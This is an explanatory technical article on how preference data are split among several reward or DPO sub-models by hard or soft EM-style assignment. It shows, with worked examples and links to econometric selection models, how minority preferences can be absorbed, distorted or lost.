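# Assigning preference data to the best-fitting model: what happens to hard-to-fit values

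## How is preference data divided among several models?

Developers train AI chat assistants partly on human preferences. They hire raters to choose which of two responses they like better, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters chose. But raters disagree. Suppose a user asks an assistant to judge the first chapter of a novel, and the assistant drafts two replies. One says bluntly that the opening is dull, and the other gently suggests that a livelier first scene might help. Nine in ten raters usually pick the blunt reply, and the rest usually pick the gentle one.

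Training a single model on all these choices produces a compromise that leans heavily towards bluntness. Training two may produce one model for each taste, but the developer has to decide which choices to train each model on, often without a record of who has which taste. A common method is to sort by fit, assigning each piece of data to the model that already predicts it best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, compares the move from one model to several with the move from an election with one winner to an election with several. Sorting by fit can lose preferences that none of the models predicts well.

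### Comparisons, scores and the limits of one model

A comparison is one record of a person choosing between two responses to the same prompt, and the person who supplies it is an annotator. From many comparisons a developer can train a reward model, which gives any response a score for how much people would like it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the chance that an annotator chooses A over B is

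P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes each chosen response more likely and each rejected one less likely, relative to the original model.

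The standard method assumes one set of scores for everybody. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. The assumption does little harm where people largely agree, but where they disagree, the model averages their preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the best-fitting single model reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. Suppose a blunt camp with 90% of the annotators picks the blunt reply 80% of the time, and a gentle camp with the other 10% picks it 30% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%, which is close to the majority's rate but far from the minority's.

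Two theorems give lower bounds on how badly a single model fits groups with different preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the gap between the single model's parameters and those that would suit a given group has a lower bound proportional to one minus the group's share, so the guaranteed gap is widest for the smallest groups. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a lower bound on the total prediction loss of any single Bradley–Terry model, however flexible. The part of that bound that comes from differences between groups is multiplied by the smallest share that any group holds on any prompt, so it is close to zero when one group is tiny. A single model can therefore be badly wrong about a few people with almost no guaranteed increase in its total loss. The same reasoning applies to systems with several models.

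### The assignment loop

Call each of the several models a sub-model. It may be a reward model, or a language model that the developer trains with DPO. In the second case the score of a response is, up to a constant factor, the logarithm of how much likelier the response has become than it was under the original language model. The loop then runs as follows, here with whole annotators as the things to sort:

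1. Start several sub-models. They have to differ a little, since identical ones would fit every annotator equally well.
2. For each annotator i and sub-model k, multiply together the probabilities that k gives to the choices i actually made. The product is the likelihood, Lᵢₖ.
3. Assign the annotator to a sub-model, or divide the annotator among several, according to these likelihoods.
4. Refit each sub-model on the data it has received.
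5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the assignments settle.

This is the pattern of expectation–maximization (EM), a general algorithm for data that come from several hidden sources. Its versions differ mainly at step 3. Hard assignment gives the annotator wholly to one sub-model:

zᵢ = the k with the largest Lᵢₖ.

Soft assignment divides the annotator in proportion to the probability that each sub-model generated the data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the standard formula:

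γᵢₖ = ηₖ Lᵢₖ / (η₁ Lᵢ₁ + … + η_K Lᵢ_K).

Here K is the number of sub-models and ηₖ is the current estimate of the share of annotators who belong to sub-model k. After each round, the new ηₖ is the average of γᵢₖ over all annotators. When step 4 refits sub-model k, it weights annotator i's comparisons by γᵢₖ.

Suppose an annotator picks the gentle reply in two comparisons and the blunt reply in a third. The blunt sub-model gives blunt choices a probability of 80%, and the gentle sub-model gives them 30%. The likelihood of the annotator's choices is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under the blunt sub-model and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 under the gentle one. Hard assignment by likelihood therefore puts all three comparisons, including the blunt choice, in the gentle sub-model. Soft assignment, if both sub-models have equal prior weight, gives 82% of the annotator's weight to the gentle sub-model and 18%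 to the blunt one.

With hard assignment, the loop is certain to stop, because each round can only improve the overall fit and there are only finitely many ways to sort a finite dataset, as Auffray (2018) notes in *A variational interpretation of classification EM*. It may not stop at the best sorting, and a different start can lead to a different one. The developer also has to choose how many sub-models to train. Using more sub-models reduces averaging over unlike people but leaves each sub-model with less data and so more random error, a trade-off that Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) derive in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*.

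### What gets assigned

The example sorted the data by annotator, keeping each person's comparisons together. Chakraborty and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Chidambaram and colleagues all do this, and the first two teams use hard assignment. This approach requires the dataset to record who made which comparison, and it assumes that each person belongs to one type throughout. Its advantage is that evidence about a person accumulates, so twenty gentle choices are much more informative than one.

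Other methods assign each comparison separately. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) gives each comparison its own set of soft weights, using the formula above with one choice in place of the product. The method therefore works on datasets without annotator labels. But assigning comparisons separately can split one annotator's choices between sub-models. Under hard assignment by likelihood, the example annotator's two gentle choices would go to the gentle sub-model and the blunt choice to the blunt one, so neither would receive all the choices of a person who mostly, but not always, likes gentleness.

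The prompt can also determine the weights. Shen and colleagues train a small network, a router, that reads the prompt and outputs a weight for each sub-model. Bohne and colleagues have a variant in which a similar network supplies the shares ηₖ. A router can learn to favor one sub-model for questions about code and another for questions about grief. But a router that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish between two people who answer it in opposite ways, since both get the same weights. How much this matters depends on how the developer distributes the prompts. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that annotators receive prompts at random, in which case a prompt carries no information about the type of person who answered it. Both teams that use routers acknowledge this limitation and allow the router to read more than the prompt, such as user instructions or facts about the user.

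### Likelihood alone, or likelihood times group size

The hard-assignment formula above compares only likelihoods, while the soft one multiplies each likelihood by the group's estimated share, ηₖ. Either kind of assignment can ignore group size or take it into account. Soft assignment ignores size if every ηₖ stays at 1/K, and hard assignment takes it into account if it picks the largest ηₖ Lᵢₖ. Whether group size is taken into account can determine where a minority's data go.

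Auffray writes out both rules for hard assignment, one using likelihood alone and the other using likelihood times group size. On a logarithmic scale, the second rule adds log ηₖ to the fit of every item that goes to sub-model k. With shares of 90% and 10%, the added terms differ by log 9, so an annotator's data go to the small group's sub-model only if they fit it more than nine times as well as the large group's. The annotator with three comparisons falls short, since 0.147 is only 4.6 times 0.032. The first rule assigns this annotator to the gentle sub-model, while the second assigns them to the blunt one. Three more comparisons in the same pattern would raise the ratio to 21, and the second rule would then choose the gentle sub-model too.

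The rule that includes group size is correct probability. If nine in ten people belong to the blunt camp, and the sub-models and shares are accurate, then somebody with this record is more likely to be a member of that camp who made uncharacteristic choices (the chance is about 66%). This makes it the better rule for guessing one person's type. But its mistakes mostly favour the large group. Members of the small group who supply few comparisons tend to be assigned to the large one, and the small group's sub-model is trained on whoever remains.

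The danger grows when data is assigned in smaller units. A single gentle choice fits the gentle sub-model 3.5 times as well as the blunt one, well short of the factor of nine needed to offset the blunt group's larger size. If a developer assigned each comparison entirely to one sub-model and accounted for group size, the gentle sub-model would receive no data from prompts like this one. Bohne and colleagues instead use soft weights, which would still give the gentle sub-model 28% of the weight of each gentle choice.

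Ignoring group size can also cause problems. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013) prove that hard assignment by likelihood alone is biased toward dividing the data into parts of similar size, and that multiplying by group size removes this bias. In one test, they fitted two clusters to 10,000 numbers drawn from a single bell curve, with no groups in it. Likelihood alone cut the curve almost exactly in half. When the rule included group size, one cluster took practically everything and the other kept only a few points at the far right edge. The test didn't use preference data, but the mechanism does not depend on what the data are about. A developer who ignores group size may find that the second sub-model has split the blunt camp in two instead of finding the gentle one, while including group size may leave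 that sub-model nearly empty.

### Preferences that fit badly, and what can become of them

Three kinds of preference are hard to fit, for different reasons. One is a minority preference, such as the gentle camp's, which is coherent and stable but held by few annotators.

No single set of scores can match inconsistent preferences. An annotator might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which would require A to score higher than itself. The best a Bradley–Terry model can do is score all three equally, which gives the three choices together a likelihood of one in eight. Any sub-model that scores them unequally does worse. The inconsistency may come from carelessness, or it may reflect something real that the scores leave out, such as wanting blunt feedback on one's own work but gentle feedback on a child's.

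A new preference is one that was absent from the data used to train the sub-models. It may come from people the developer never recruited, or concern a new subject. Even if every sub-model predicts it badly, the formulas still assign it to one or more of them, because they use only relative fit. If two sub-models have equal shares, likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.09 produce soft weights of 91% and 9%, and so do likelihoods of 0.001 and 0.0001. The weights therefore don't distinguish an annotator whom one sub-model describes well from an annotator whom both describe badly.

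Any of these preferences can be absorbed, distorted or ignored instead of being represented faithfully. A preference is absorbed if its group has no sub-model and its data go to another group's. For example, the gentle camp's choices might all be used to train the blunt sub-model, softening it slightly. A preference is distorted if its group has a sub-model that has learned something other than what the group prefers. A "gentle" sub-model that received only the camp's most extreme choices, for instance, might have learned to flatter. A preference is ignored if its data drop out or count for so little that they affect no sub-model.

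The basic loop keeps all the data, because each item's weights add up to one, but the steps around it do discard data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce several annotators' judgments of a pair to the majority's choice before training begins. That may leave no gentle choices to divide among the models.

All of this can happen while the developer's usual measure of success improves. That measure is average accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Suppose the blunt camp supplies 90% of the comparisons and the gentle camp 10%. One reward model predicts the blunt camp's choices 80% of the time and the gentle camp's 60% of the time, so its average accuracy is 78%. The developer then switches to two sub-models, both of which specialise in varieties of bluntness. Accuracy rises to 88% for the blunt camp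 and falls to 40% for the gentle camp. The average rises to 83%, so a developer who checks only that figure would see an improvement.

Those figures are invented, but a measured result with a single reward model is similar. When Chakraborty and colleagues raised the ratio of two simulated groups in the training data from 1:1 to 10:1, accuracy on the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%. Average accuracy also fell, from 69% to 57%, but only because they weighted the two groups equally. It would have stayed at 69% if they had weighted the groups by the 10:1 training ratio.

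*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which annotators judge whether posts are hateful or merely offensive. Its results suggest that training on aggregated labels makes a model overconfident specifically on the posts that people dispute. The study tested only this distinction, in one dataset with one family of models, and it offers the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, a reward model's confidence would not help identify the prompts on which a minority had been overruled, which is another reason the loss might go unnoticed.

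## What does sorting by fit do to the data each model learns from?

Sorting by fit selects each sub-model's training data using the same choices that the sub-model has to learn. Take the blunt and gentle camps again, with A as the blunt reply and B as the gentle one. The majority, 90% of annotators, chooses A over B with probability 0.8. The minority, the other 10%, now has the opposite taste and chooses A with probability 0.2. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 0.8 to 0.2 correspond to a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. A faithful pair of sub-models would therefore have a gap of 1.39 in favor of A for the majority and the same gap in favor of B for the minority.

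To rule out bad luck as an explanation, suppose the developer has a very large number of annotators and the two sub-models already have these true values when the sorting begins.

### Sorting single comparisons

Suppose the developer assigns each comparison wholly to the sub-model that gives it the higher likelihood, ignoring group size. An A-choice has a probability of 0.8 under the majority's sub-model and 0.2 under the minority's, so every A-choice goes to the majority's sub-model. Every B-choice goes to the minority's. The two shares of the data are:

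A-choices: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

B-choices: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%

Members of the majority choose the gentle reply (B) only one time in five, but they outnumber the minority nine to one. The "minority" sub-model receives 26% of all comparisons, and 18 of those 26 percentage points are B-choices by the majority, so 69% of its data come from the majority. A fifth of the minority's own comparisons, those where it chose A, go to the majority's sub-model, where they make up less than 3% of the data.

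Sorting also removes all disagreement from each sub-model's data. The minority's sub-model receives only B-choices, so when the developer refits it, a larger gap always fits better. A gap of 1.39 gives each of those choices a probability of 80%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The same is true of the majority's sub-model, which receives only A-choices. In practice the gaps stay finite, because developers stop training early or penalize large scores, and because a reward model shares its parameters across many prompts. Those training decisions then determine how strong the preference appears, because the sorted data no longer contain that information.

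This is distortion because the minority's sub-model prefers the right response, but much more strongly than the minority does. The size of the gap affects the assistant that the developer trains on the sub-model. With the usual penalty for diverging from the original language model, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds of B against A by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the true gap multiplies the odds by 4, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by 148. The developer could detect the exaggeration using comparisons set aside before sorting, as long as they aren't also sorted by fit.

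The same two sub-models would emerge if there were no minority and every annotator chose A 74% of the time. The A-choices would again go to one sub-model and the B-choices to the other, in the same proportions. The developer would have a "blunt" and a "gentle" sub-model, with no sign that the annotators were not actually divided into two camps.

Soft assignment does better here. If it starts from the true probabilities and group sizes, the minority's sub-model receives 0.08/0.26 = 31% of the weight of each B-choice and 0.02/0.74 = 2.7% of the weight of each A-choice. Over the whole dataset, the sub-model's weighted data is 80% B and 20% A, which is the minority's true rate, so soft assignment keeps the true values. It does this without identifying who belongs to the minority. Whether it could have found the true values from single comparisons is a harder question.

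### Sorting annotators

Keeping each person's comparisons together can help even if each person makes only two. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers what a developer must know about annotators to align one model with the average of their differing preferences. Its minimal example of such information is a link between two comparisons by the same person.

Let the developer now assign whole annotators by likelihood times group size, again using the true values. Suppose an annotator has made a choices of A and b choices of B. Each B-choice is four times as likely under the minority's sub-model as under the majority's, and each A-choice is a quarter as likely. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4^(b − a). Since the majority is nine times as large, the annotator goes to the minority's sub-model only if

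4^(b − a) > 9.

B-choices must outnumber A-choices by at least two, because a difference of one gives a ratio of 4, which is too small, and a difference of two gives 16.

If each annotator supplies a single comparison, nobody can meet that condition. All the data, including the minority's, go to one sub-model, which learns that people choose A 74% of the time. Each assignment is still the more likely guess about that person. Shapiro (1977), in *Classification by Maximum Posterior Probability*, showed that this kind of rule can sort observations from two subpopulations all into one, and found in simulations that this may happen in small samples too.

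With two comparisons each, an annotator must choose B both times to be assigned to the minority's cluster. About 64% of the minority do so, and the other 36% are assigned to the majority's cluster. But 4% of the majority also choose B both times. They make up 3.6% of all annotators, while correctly assigned members of the minority make up 6.4%, so 36% of the minority's cluster comes from the majority. The cluster still contains exactly 10% of all annotators, the true size of the minority, so its size is not evidence that its members were assigned correctly.

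The same arithmetic for longer records gives the following figures.

| Comparisons per annotator | Share of the minority absorbed | Share of the minority's cluster from the majority | B-choices in the cluster's data (true rate 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | no cluster | no cluster |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| 3 | 49% | 12% | 100% |
| 4 | 18% | 23% | 85% |
| 5 | 26% | 8% | 88% |
| 10 | 3% | 6% | 80% |
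| 20 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 80% |

The figures do not improve steadily, because an odd number of comparisons cannot produce a margin of exactly two. An annotator with five comparisons needs four B-choices to qualify, and about 26% of the minority makes fewer. Those who qualify have unusually one-sided records, so the refitted sub-model has a gap of 2.02 instead of 1.39. Absorption and distortion occur together because the moderate members of the minority are assigned to the majority's sub-model, and the minority's sub-model learns from the rest.

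The loop also stops at the result in each row of the table. If the developer refits both sub-models on the sorted data, updates the group sizes and sorts again, no annotator changes groups. Further rounds therefore don't correct any errors, even though the loop began with the correct answer.

If the assignment ignores group size, an annotator who makes five comparisons needs only three B-choices to join the minority's cluster. The share of minority annotators absorbed into the majority's cluster falls from 26% to 6%, but the majority's share of the minority's cluster rises from 8% to 36%. A developer who knew these error rates could in principle undo the contamination, but the rates depend on the true preferences, which the developer is trying to discover.

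### Why a hard cut exaggerates differences

The exaggeration also occurs when the data are measurements on a scale rather than yes-or-no choices. Suppose a noisy measurement places each annotator on a scale from gentle to blunt, and the annotators form two equally large groups. Measurements of the gentle group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered at −1, and those of the blunt group follow one centered at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best hard rule cuts the scale at zero. The developer then estimates each group's center by averaging the measurements on its side of the cut.

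Write the true centers as ±μ, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Half of all the measurements lie above zero, and each group makes up half of the population, so those two factors of one half cancel. The average above zero is

m = ∫₀^∞ y φ(y − μ) dy + ∫₀^∞ y φ(y + μ) dy.

The first integral is the blunt group's contribution and equals μΦ(μ) + φ(μ). The second comes from members of the gentle group who landed on the wrong side, and it equals φ(μ) − μΦ(−μ). Adding them gives

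m = μ[2Φ(μ) − 1] + 2φ(μ).

For μ = 1 this is 0.683 + 0.484 = 1.17. The estimated centers are about −1.17 and +1.17, so the groups appear 17% further apart than they are.

That number results from two errors that partly cancel. The blunt group has lost its least blunt members, and those who remain average 1.29. (The excess of 0.29 is the ratio φ(1)/Φ(1), known in econometrics as the inverse Mills ratio.) Members of the gentle group that fall above the cut make up 16% of the data there and average 0.53, which lowers the estimate to 1.17, still above the true value of 1. Kearns and colleagues describe the combined effect as a reflection of the tail, in which each group's measurements beyond the cut are folded back onto its own side. When they ran hard assignment on 10,000 numbers from two bell curves centered at ±2, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the centers moved from their true values to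 about ±2.13. The formula, adjusted for the wider spread, gives the same figure. The estimated standard deviations also fell, to about 1.3, so the groups looked more compact as well as further apart.

If there are no groups, μ is zero and the formula reduces to 2φ(0) = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Cutting one homogeneous population in half therefore produces two apparent groups centered at −0.80 and +0.80. Andrae, Melchior and Bartelmann (2010) derive this number in *Soft clustering analysis of galaxy morphologies*, where they warn astronomers about sorting galaxies into types. In their simulations, weighting the average by the true membership probabilities removed the bias even where the groups overlapped, as soft assignment did in the 90/10 example.

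The general result is much older. Bryant and Williamson (1978) showed in *Asymptotic Behavior of Classification Maximum Likelihood Estimates* that hard assignment gives asymptotically biased estimates, meaning that the error remains however much data the analyst collects. Their numerical examples covered normal distributions and a problem in genetics. They concluded that the bias can be severe, but found no simple way to tell when it will be.

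Serov, Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures*, explain why extra data don't help. They divide the error into a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and a part that does not depend on n. Hard assignment has the second part because it is equivalent to fitting the groups as if the data contained almost no noise, so it treats noise as a difference between groups. In an extreme test, they gave hard and soft assignment algorithms ten million very noisy copies of two portraits. Soft assignment with the correct noise level recovered the portraits, while hard assignment returned images that looked like noise.

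Their analysis also finds a similar bias in soft assignment that assumes too little noise when the groups overlap heavily. They did not study preferences, but the 90/10 example shows how an overconfident sub-model could cause the same bias there. Suppose soft assignment of single comparisons starts with the correct group sizes but with gaps of 5 instead of the true 1.39. The minority's sub-model then gets 94% of the weight of each B-choice, compared with 31% under the true values. One refit raises its gap to 6.1 and its estimated share of the population from 10% to 25%, and further refits change neither number. With such confident sub-models, soft assignment does almost the same thing as a hard cut.

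### How refitting entrenches the first sorting

Most of the calculations so far started from the true values, which no developer knows. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a study of how to estimate average preferences when people differ, starts more realistically. It adapts the hard-assignment loop from Chakraborty and colleagues, giving the sub-models random starting values scattered around the single model that best fits everyone.

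In the 90/10 example, the single best model predicts that people choose A 74% of the time. Suppose the random scatter produces one sub-model that predicts 79% and another that predicts 69%, and each annotator supplies five comparisons. Neither sub-model resembles the minority, but the second fits anyone who chose B at least twice slightly better than the first does. It therefore receives nearly the whole minority along with 26% of the majority. Because the majority is so large, it makes up 70% of the annotators in this cluster. After refitting, the second sub-model predicts B 55% of the time, close to indifference. The first has lost its less consistent members and now predicts A 89% of the time. If the developer sorts again, every annotator stays in the same cluster.

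If the loop had started from the true preference rates, still ignoring group size, it would have stopped with a minority sub-model that predicts B 75% of the time instead of 55%, close to the true 80%. A common remedy is to run the loop from many starting points and keep the result that fits best, but here that would select the wrong one. The average log-loss per comparison (lower is better) is 0.463 for the sorting with the 55% sub-model and 0.478 for the sorting with the 75% sub-model. The wrong sorting fits better because splitting the majority improves the fit for more people than finding the minority does.

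Once the loop has reached the indifferent sub-model, it stays there even if the rule includes group size. But including group size changes which stopping point has the best overall score. The best is then the sorting in the table, with 26% of the minority absorbed. Trying many starting points is therefore useful with that rule, but can be harmful without it.

Kearns and colleagues found a similar pattern with a group that should have been easy to find. They drew 95% of their data from a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% from a narrow spike at 5. From one starting point, hard assignment by likelihood alone put the centers at −0.22 and 0.91, which split the large group and missed the spike. Another stopping point had centers at 0.02 and 4.99, almost exactly right, but it scored slightly worse on the measure the algorithm minimizes. The version that included group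 size found a solution close to the correct one.

With very noisy data, the starting point can determine almost all of what each model learns. Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel (2024), in *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models*, generated two million images of pure noise and assigned each one to whichever of twelve portraits of mathematicians it matched best. When they averaged the images in each group, the twelve portraits reappeared. One round of soft assignment had the same effect. For two opposite templates of unit length, their formula for hard assignment gives an average of 0.80 times the template, which matches the mean of the upper half of a standard bell curve. They also proved that, on average, the effect is stronger when the templates are less alike.

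A developer could make the same mistake by starting a "gentle" sub-model from a guess about what the minority wants. If the annotators' choices are mostly noise, sorting by fit will tend to select the ones that agree with the guess, and refitting will appear to confirm it. This is the extreme case, since real preference data are not pure noise. More rounds of soft assignment may help only slowly. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) analyzes how to recover a signal from noisy, shifted copies. It finds that the number of rounds needed to move substantially away from a small starting estimate grows at least in inverse proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio. A developer who stops after a few rounds could mistake slow progress for convergence.

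Small clusters may also shrink further. Balanov and colleagues mention a "rich get richer" pattern in noisy data, in which a few clusters attract most of the observations and others stay almost empty. When the rule includes group size, an empty cluster can never recover, because its likelihood is multiplied by an estimated share of zero. This happens to the minority in the 90/10 example when each annotator supplies one comparison.

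In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem of small clusters while training reward models with a similar loop. They note that a model can overfit when its cluster has few users, which disturbs the next round of assignment. To address this, they use a "leaky" update, in which each reward model trains at full weight on its own users and at a small constant weight on everyone else.

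They tested the leak on 30 simulated users, who each labeled 50 or 100 short clips of a simulated robot as good or bad. Compared with ordinary hard assignment, the leak raised the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users in all four robot environments. The gain was large in one, from 0.364 to 0.481, and between 0.01 and 0.03 in the other three. But these results used a component that had learned about the robots' movements in advance, without preference labels. Without this component, the leak helped the worst-off users in two environments and hurt them in the other two.

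A leak that is harmless between groups of equal size can cancel most of a small group's preference, because the amount of data leaking in grows with the size of the other group. Suppose the developer in the 90/10 example sorts every annotator correctly and then applies a leak of 0.1. The minority's sub-model receives a weight of 0.10 from its own group and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 from the majority. It therefore learns to choose A 48% of the time, although the minority's true rate is 20%.

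### When the harm becomes small

All these errors come from overlap between the groups, so they shrink as the groups move apart. In the continuous example, true centers at ±0.5 produce estimates of ±0.90, an error of 79%. The error falls to 17% for centers at ±1, about 1% at ±2, and less than 0.1% at ±3. Serov and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks exponentially in the square of the distance between the groups, measured relative to the noise.

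Sorting every individual correctly is a stricter goal, since a larger sample contains more extreme individuals. *Asymptotics for The k-means* (2022) shows that the standard hard-assignment algorithm for numerical data recovers the true groups if the distance between them grows faster than the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. That rate is slow, but recruiting more people does not increase the distance between real groups.

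Hard assignment can be the better choice when misassignments are rare enough. In *Bias-Reduced Estimation of Finite Mixtures*, Langevin (2026) acknowledges that the standard hard-assignment loop gives inconsistent estimates, but notes that ordinary soft estimation is also biased in finite samples. Where groups overlap, a few outliers can pull one group's estimates far from the truth. Langevin proves that a hard-assignment method is consistent if its share of misassigned observations falls to zero as the data grow. On health spending records, the proposed method reduced prediction error on new data by about 17.6% compared with the best soft result. In Langevin's simulations, however, neither approach was reliably better once the rate of misassignment rose above zero. The 90/10 example with only a few comparisons per person is well outside the range that favors hard assignment.

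Collecting more comparisons from each person is the practical way to separate the groups in preference data. With 20 comparisons each, the errors in the table nearly disappear. The errors fall faster when the groups disagree more sharply. When one group chooses A with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, each extra comparison eventually multiplies the error rate by about 2√(p(1 − p)). For 80% against 20%, this factor is 0.8, so three more comparisons roughly halve the errors. For 60% against 40%, it is 0.98, so halving the errors takes about 34 more comparisons.

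The comparisons also have to concern something on which the groups differ. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, state this condition for a related problem, sorting records of sequential behavior by the hidden process that produced them. They prove that the groups can be recovered exactly from enough sufficiently long records if every two groups differ in at least one situation that occurs reasonably often in both. Their method measures the distances between records before clustering them. On a simulated grid world, it labeled 96.6% of the records correctly, compared with 73.2% for soft assignment from a random start, so the starting point still mattered.

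Only prompts on which the blunt and gentle camps disagree help tell them apart. If only one prompt in ten divides them, and prompts are chosen without regard to this difference, an annotator has to supply about 200 comparisons to provide the 20 informative ones in the last row of the table.

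## Which selection problem is this, and can hidden groups be recovered at all?

Since the 1970s, econometricians have worked on samples whose contents depend on the outcome under study. Their best-known remedy, Heckman's correction, uses the inverse Mills ratio, which appeared above as the amount by which a hard cut shifted the blunt group's average. Heckman's correction deals with missing outcomes, so adding the same term to each sub-model would not solve the problem here. Sorted preference data includes every outcome, but the developer doesn't know which group each one came from. With some kinds of data, the developer cannot recover the groups however many records they collect.

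### Wages of people who work

Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed how to estimate a relationship from a nonrandom sample. In one example, surveys record wages only for women who have jobs, and a woman works if the wage she can get exceeds her reservation wage, the lowest she would accept. Women with unusually good offers for their schooling are therefore more likely to work, so the average wage of working women overstates what the others could earn.

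The model has two equations, which Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, writes in roughly this form:

selected if w′γ + u > 0

y = f(x) + ε, recorded only if selected

Here y is the wage, and f(x) is the average wage that all women with characteristics x, such as schooling, could earn. The list w holds the recorded facts that affect whether a woman works, such as her schooling and number of young children. The list γ holds their weights, so w′γ is a weighted sum. The terms u and ε are the unrecorded influences on working and on the wage. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 1 and σ respectively and a correlation of ρ.

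Among women who work, the average wage is then

E[y | x, w, selected] = f(x) + ρσλ(w′γ), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t).

Here λ is the inverse Mills ratio. Suppose σ is $5 an hour and ρ is 0.6. Women with w′γ = 0 have a 50% chance of working, and λ(0) is 0.80, so those who work earn on average $2.39 an hour more than f(x). At w′γ = 1.5, 93% of women work, and they earn on average only $0.42 an hour more than f(x).

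Heckman treated the extra term as a variable omitted from the wage regression, which suggests estimating it and adding it to the regression. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) describes the two steps. The analyst first estimates γ using everyone in the survey, working or not, and computes λ for each woman who works. The analyst then regresses wages on x and λ, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

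The second step works well only if w contains an instrument, a variable that affects whether a woman works but not the wage she could earn. Without one, λ depends on the same variables as f(x). Mai and Wu note that λ is close to a straight line over much of its range, so its effect is hard to separate from that of x. Good instruments are hard to find. For example, having young children can keep a woman from working, but it may also have kept her from gaining experience that would have raised her wage.

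If ρ is zero, selection depends only on recorded variables (selection on observables), and reweighting can remove the bias. For example, if a quarter of the women in a category work, each working woman sampled from it counts four times. If ρ is not zero, there is selection on unobservables, and Howe points out that weights based on recorded variables cannot recover f(x) even when the selection probabilities are exactly right. The working women in each category are unrepresentative of that category, so counting each of them four times preserves the bias. Howe confirmed this in simulations with neural networks.

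A router that assigns preference data using only the prompt selects on observables. Its experts receive different prompts, but the choices on any given prompt are in the same proportions as in the full data. Sorting by likelihood uses the choices themselves, so it changes those proportions.

### Sorted outcomes and unknown regimes

Economists also have models in which everyone has an outcome, but different people's outcomes come from different equations. Roy (1951), in *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings*, imagined a community whose members either hunt or fish, depending on which pays them better. The hunters' incomes show what hunting pays the people who chose it, but not what it would have paid the fishers. Sorting by fit similarly assigns each record to the sub-model that fits it best, but it has no unobserved second outcome like the income a hunter would have earned from fishing.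 An annotator has only one record of choices, and the developer can compute its likelihood under every sub-model.

A switching regression gives each regime its own equation, such as one for wages in union jobs and another for wages elsewhere. If the analyst knows each worker's regime, Heckman's method extends directly: each equation gets its own Mills term, positive or negative according to which side of the selection rule the workers fall on. If the analyst does not know the regimes, there are no two samples to correct. The data form a single pool in which the probability density of a wage y is

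η₁ g₁(y | x) + η₂ g₂(y | x),

where g₁ and g₂ are the densities under the two equations and η₁ and η₂ are the regimes' shares. A density of this kind is a mixture.

| Model | What the analyst has | Counterpart in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Heckman's selection model | Wages of workers, and a record of who does not work | Choices of those who answered, and a record of who did not |
| Roy model | Each person's income in the occupation they chose | None that is close, because every sub-model can score every record |
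| Switching regression, known regimes | Wages and the regime behind each one | Comparisons labeled with the annotator's true camp |
| Switching regression, unknown regimes | Wages only | Comparisons with no record of the annotator's camp |

The last row describes sorting by fit. Replacing wage densities with the likelihood Lᵢₖ of annotator i's choices under sub-model k, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product over annotators of

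η₁Lᵢ₁ + … + η_K Lᵢ_K.

Soft assignment with EM optimizes this function, so it needs no separate selection correction, provided that the sub-models can represent the true preferences and EM reaches the right maximum. Hard assignment instead estimates the regimes and then treats those estimates as known.

Switching regressions give reason for caution about what a good fit proves. *Estimating Mixtures of Normal Distributions and Switching Regressions* (Quandt and Ramsey, 1978) proposed an alternative to maximum likelihood, which can break down for continuous data. If one regime fits a single observation perfectly, the likelihood grows without limit as that regime's variance shrinks toward zero. This particular failure cannot occur with choices between two responses, because the probability of a choice cannot exceed one.

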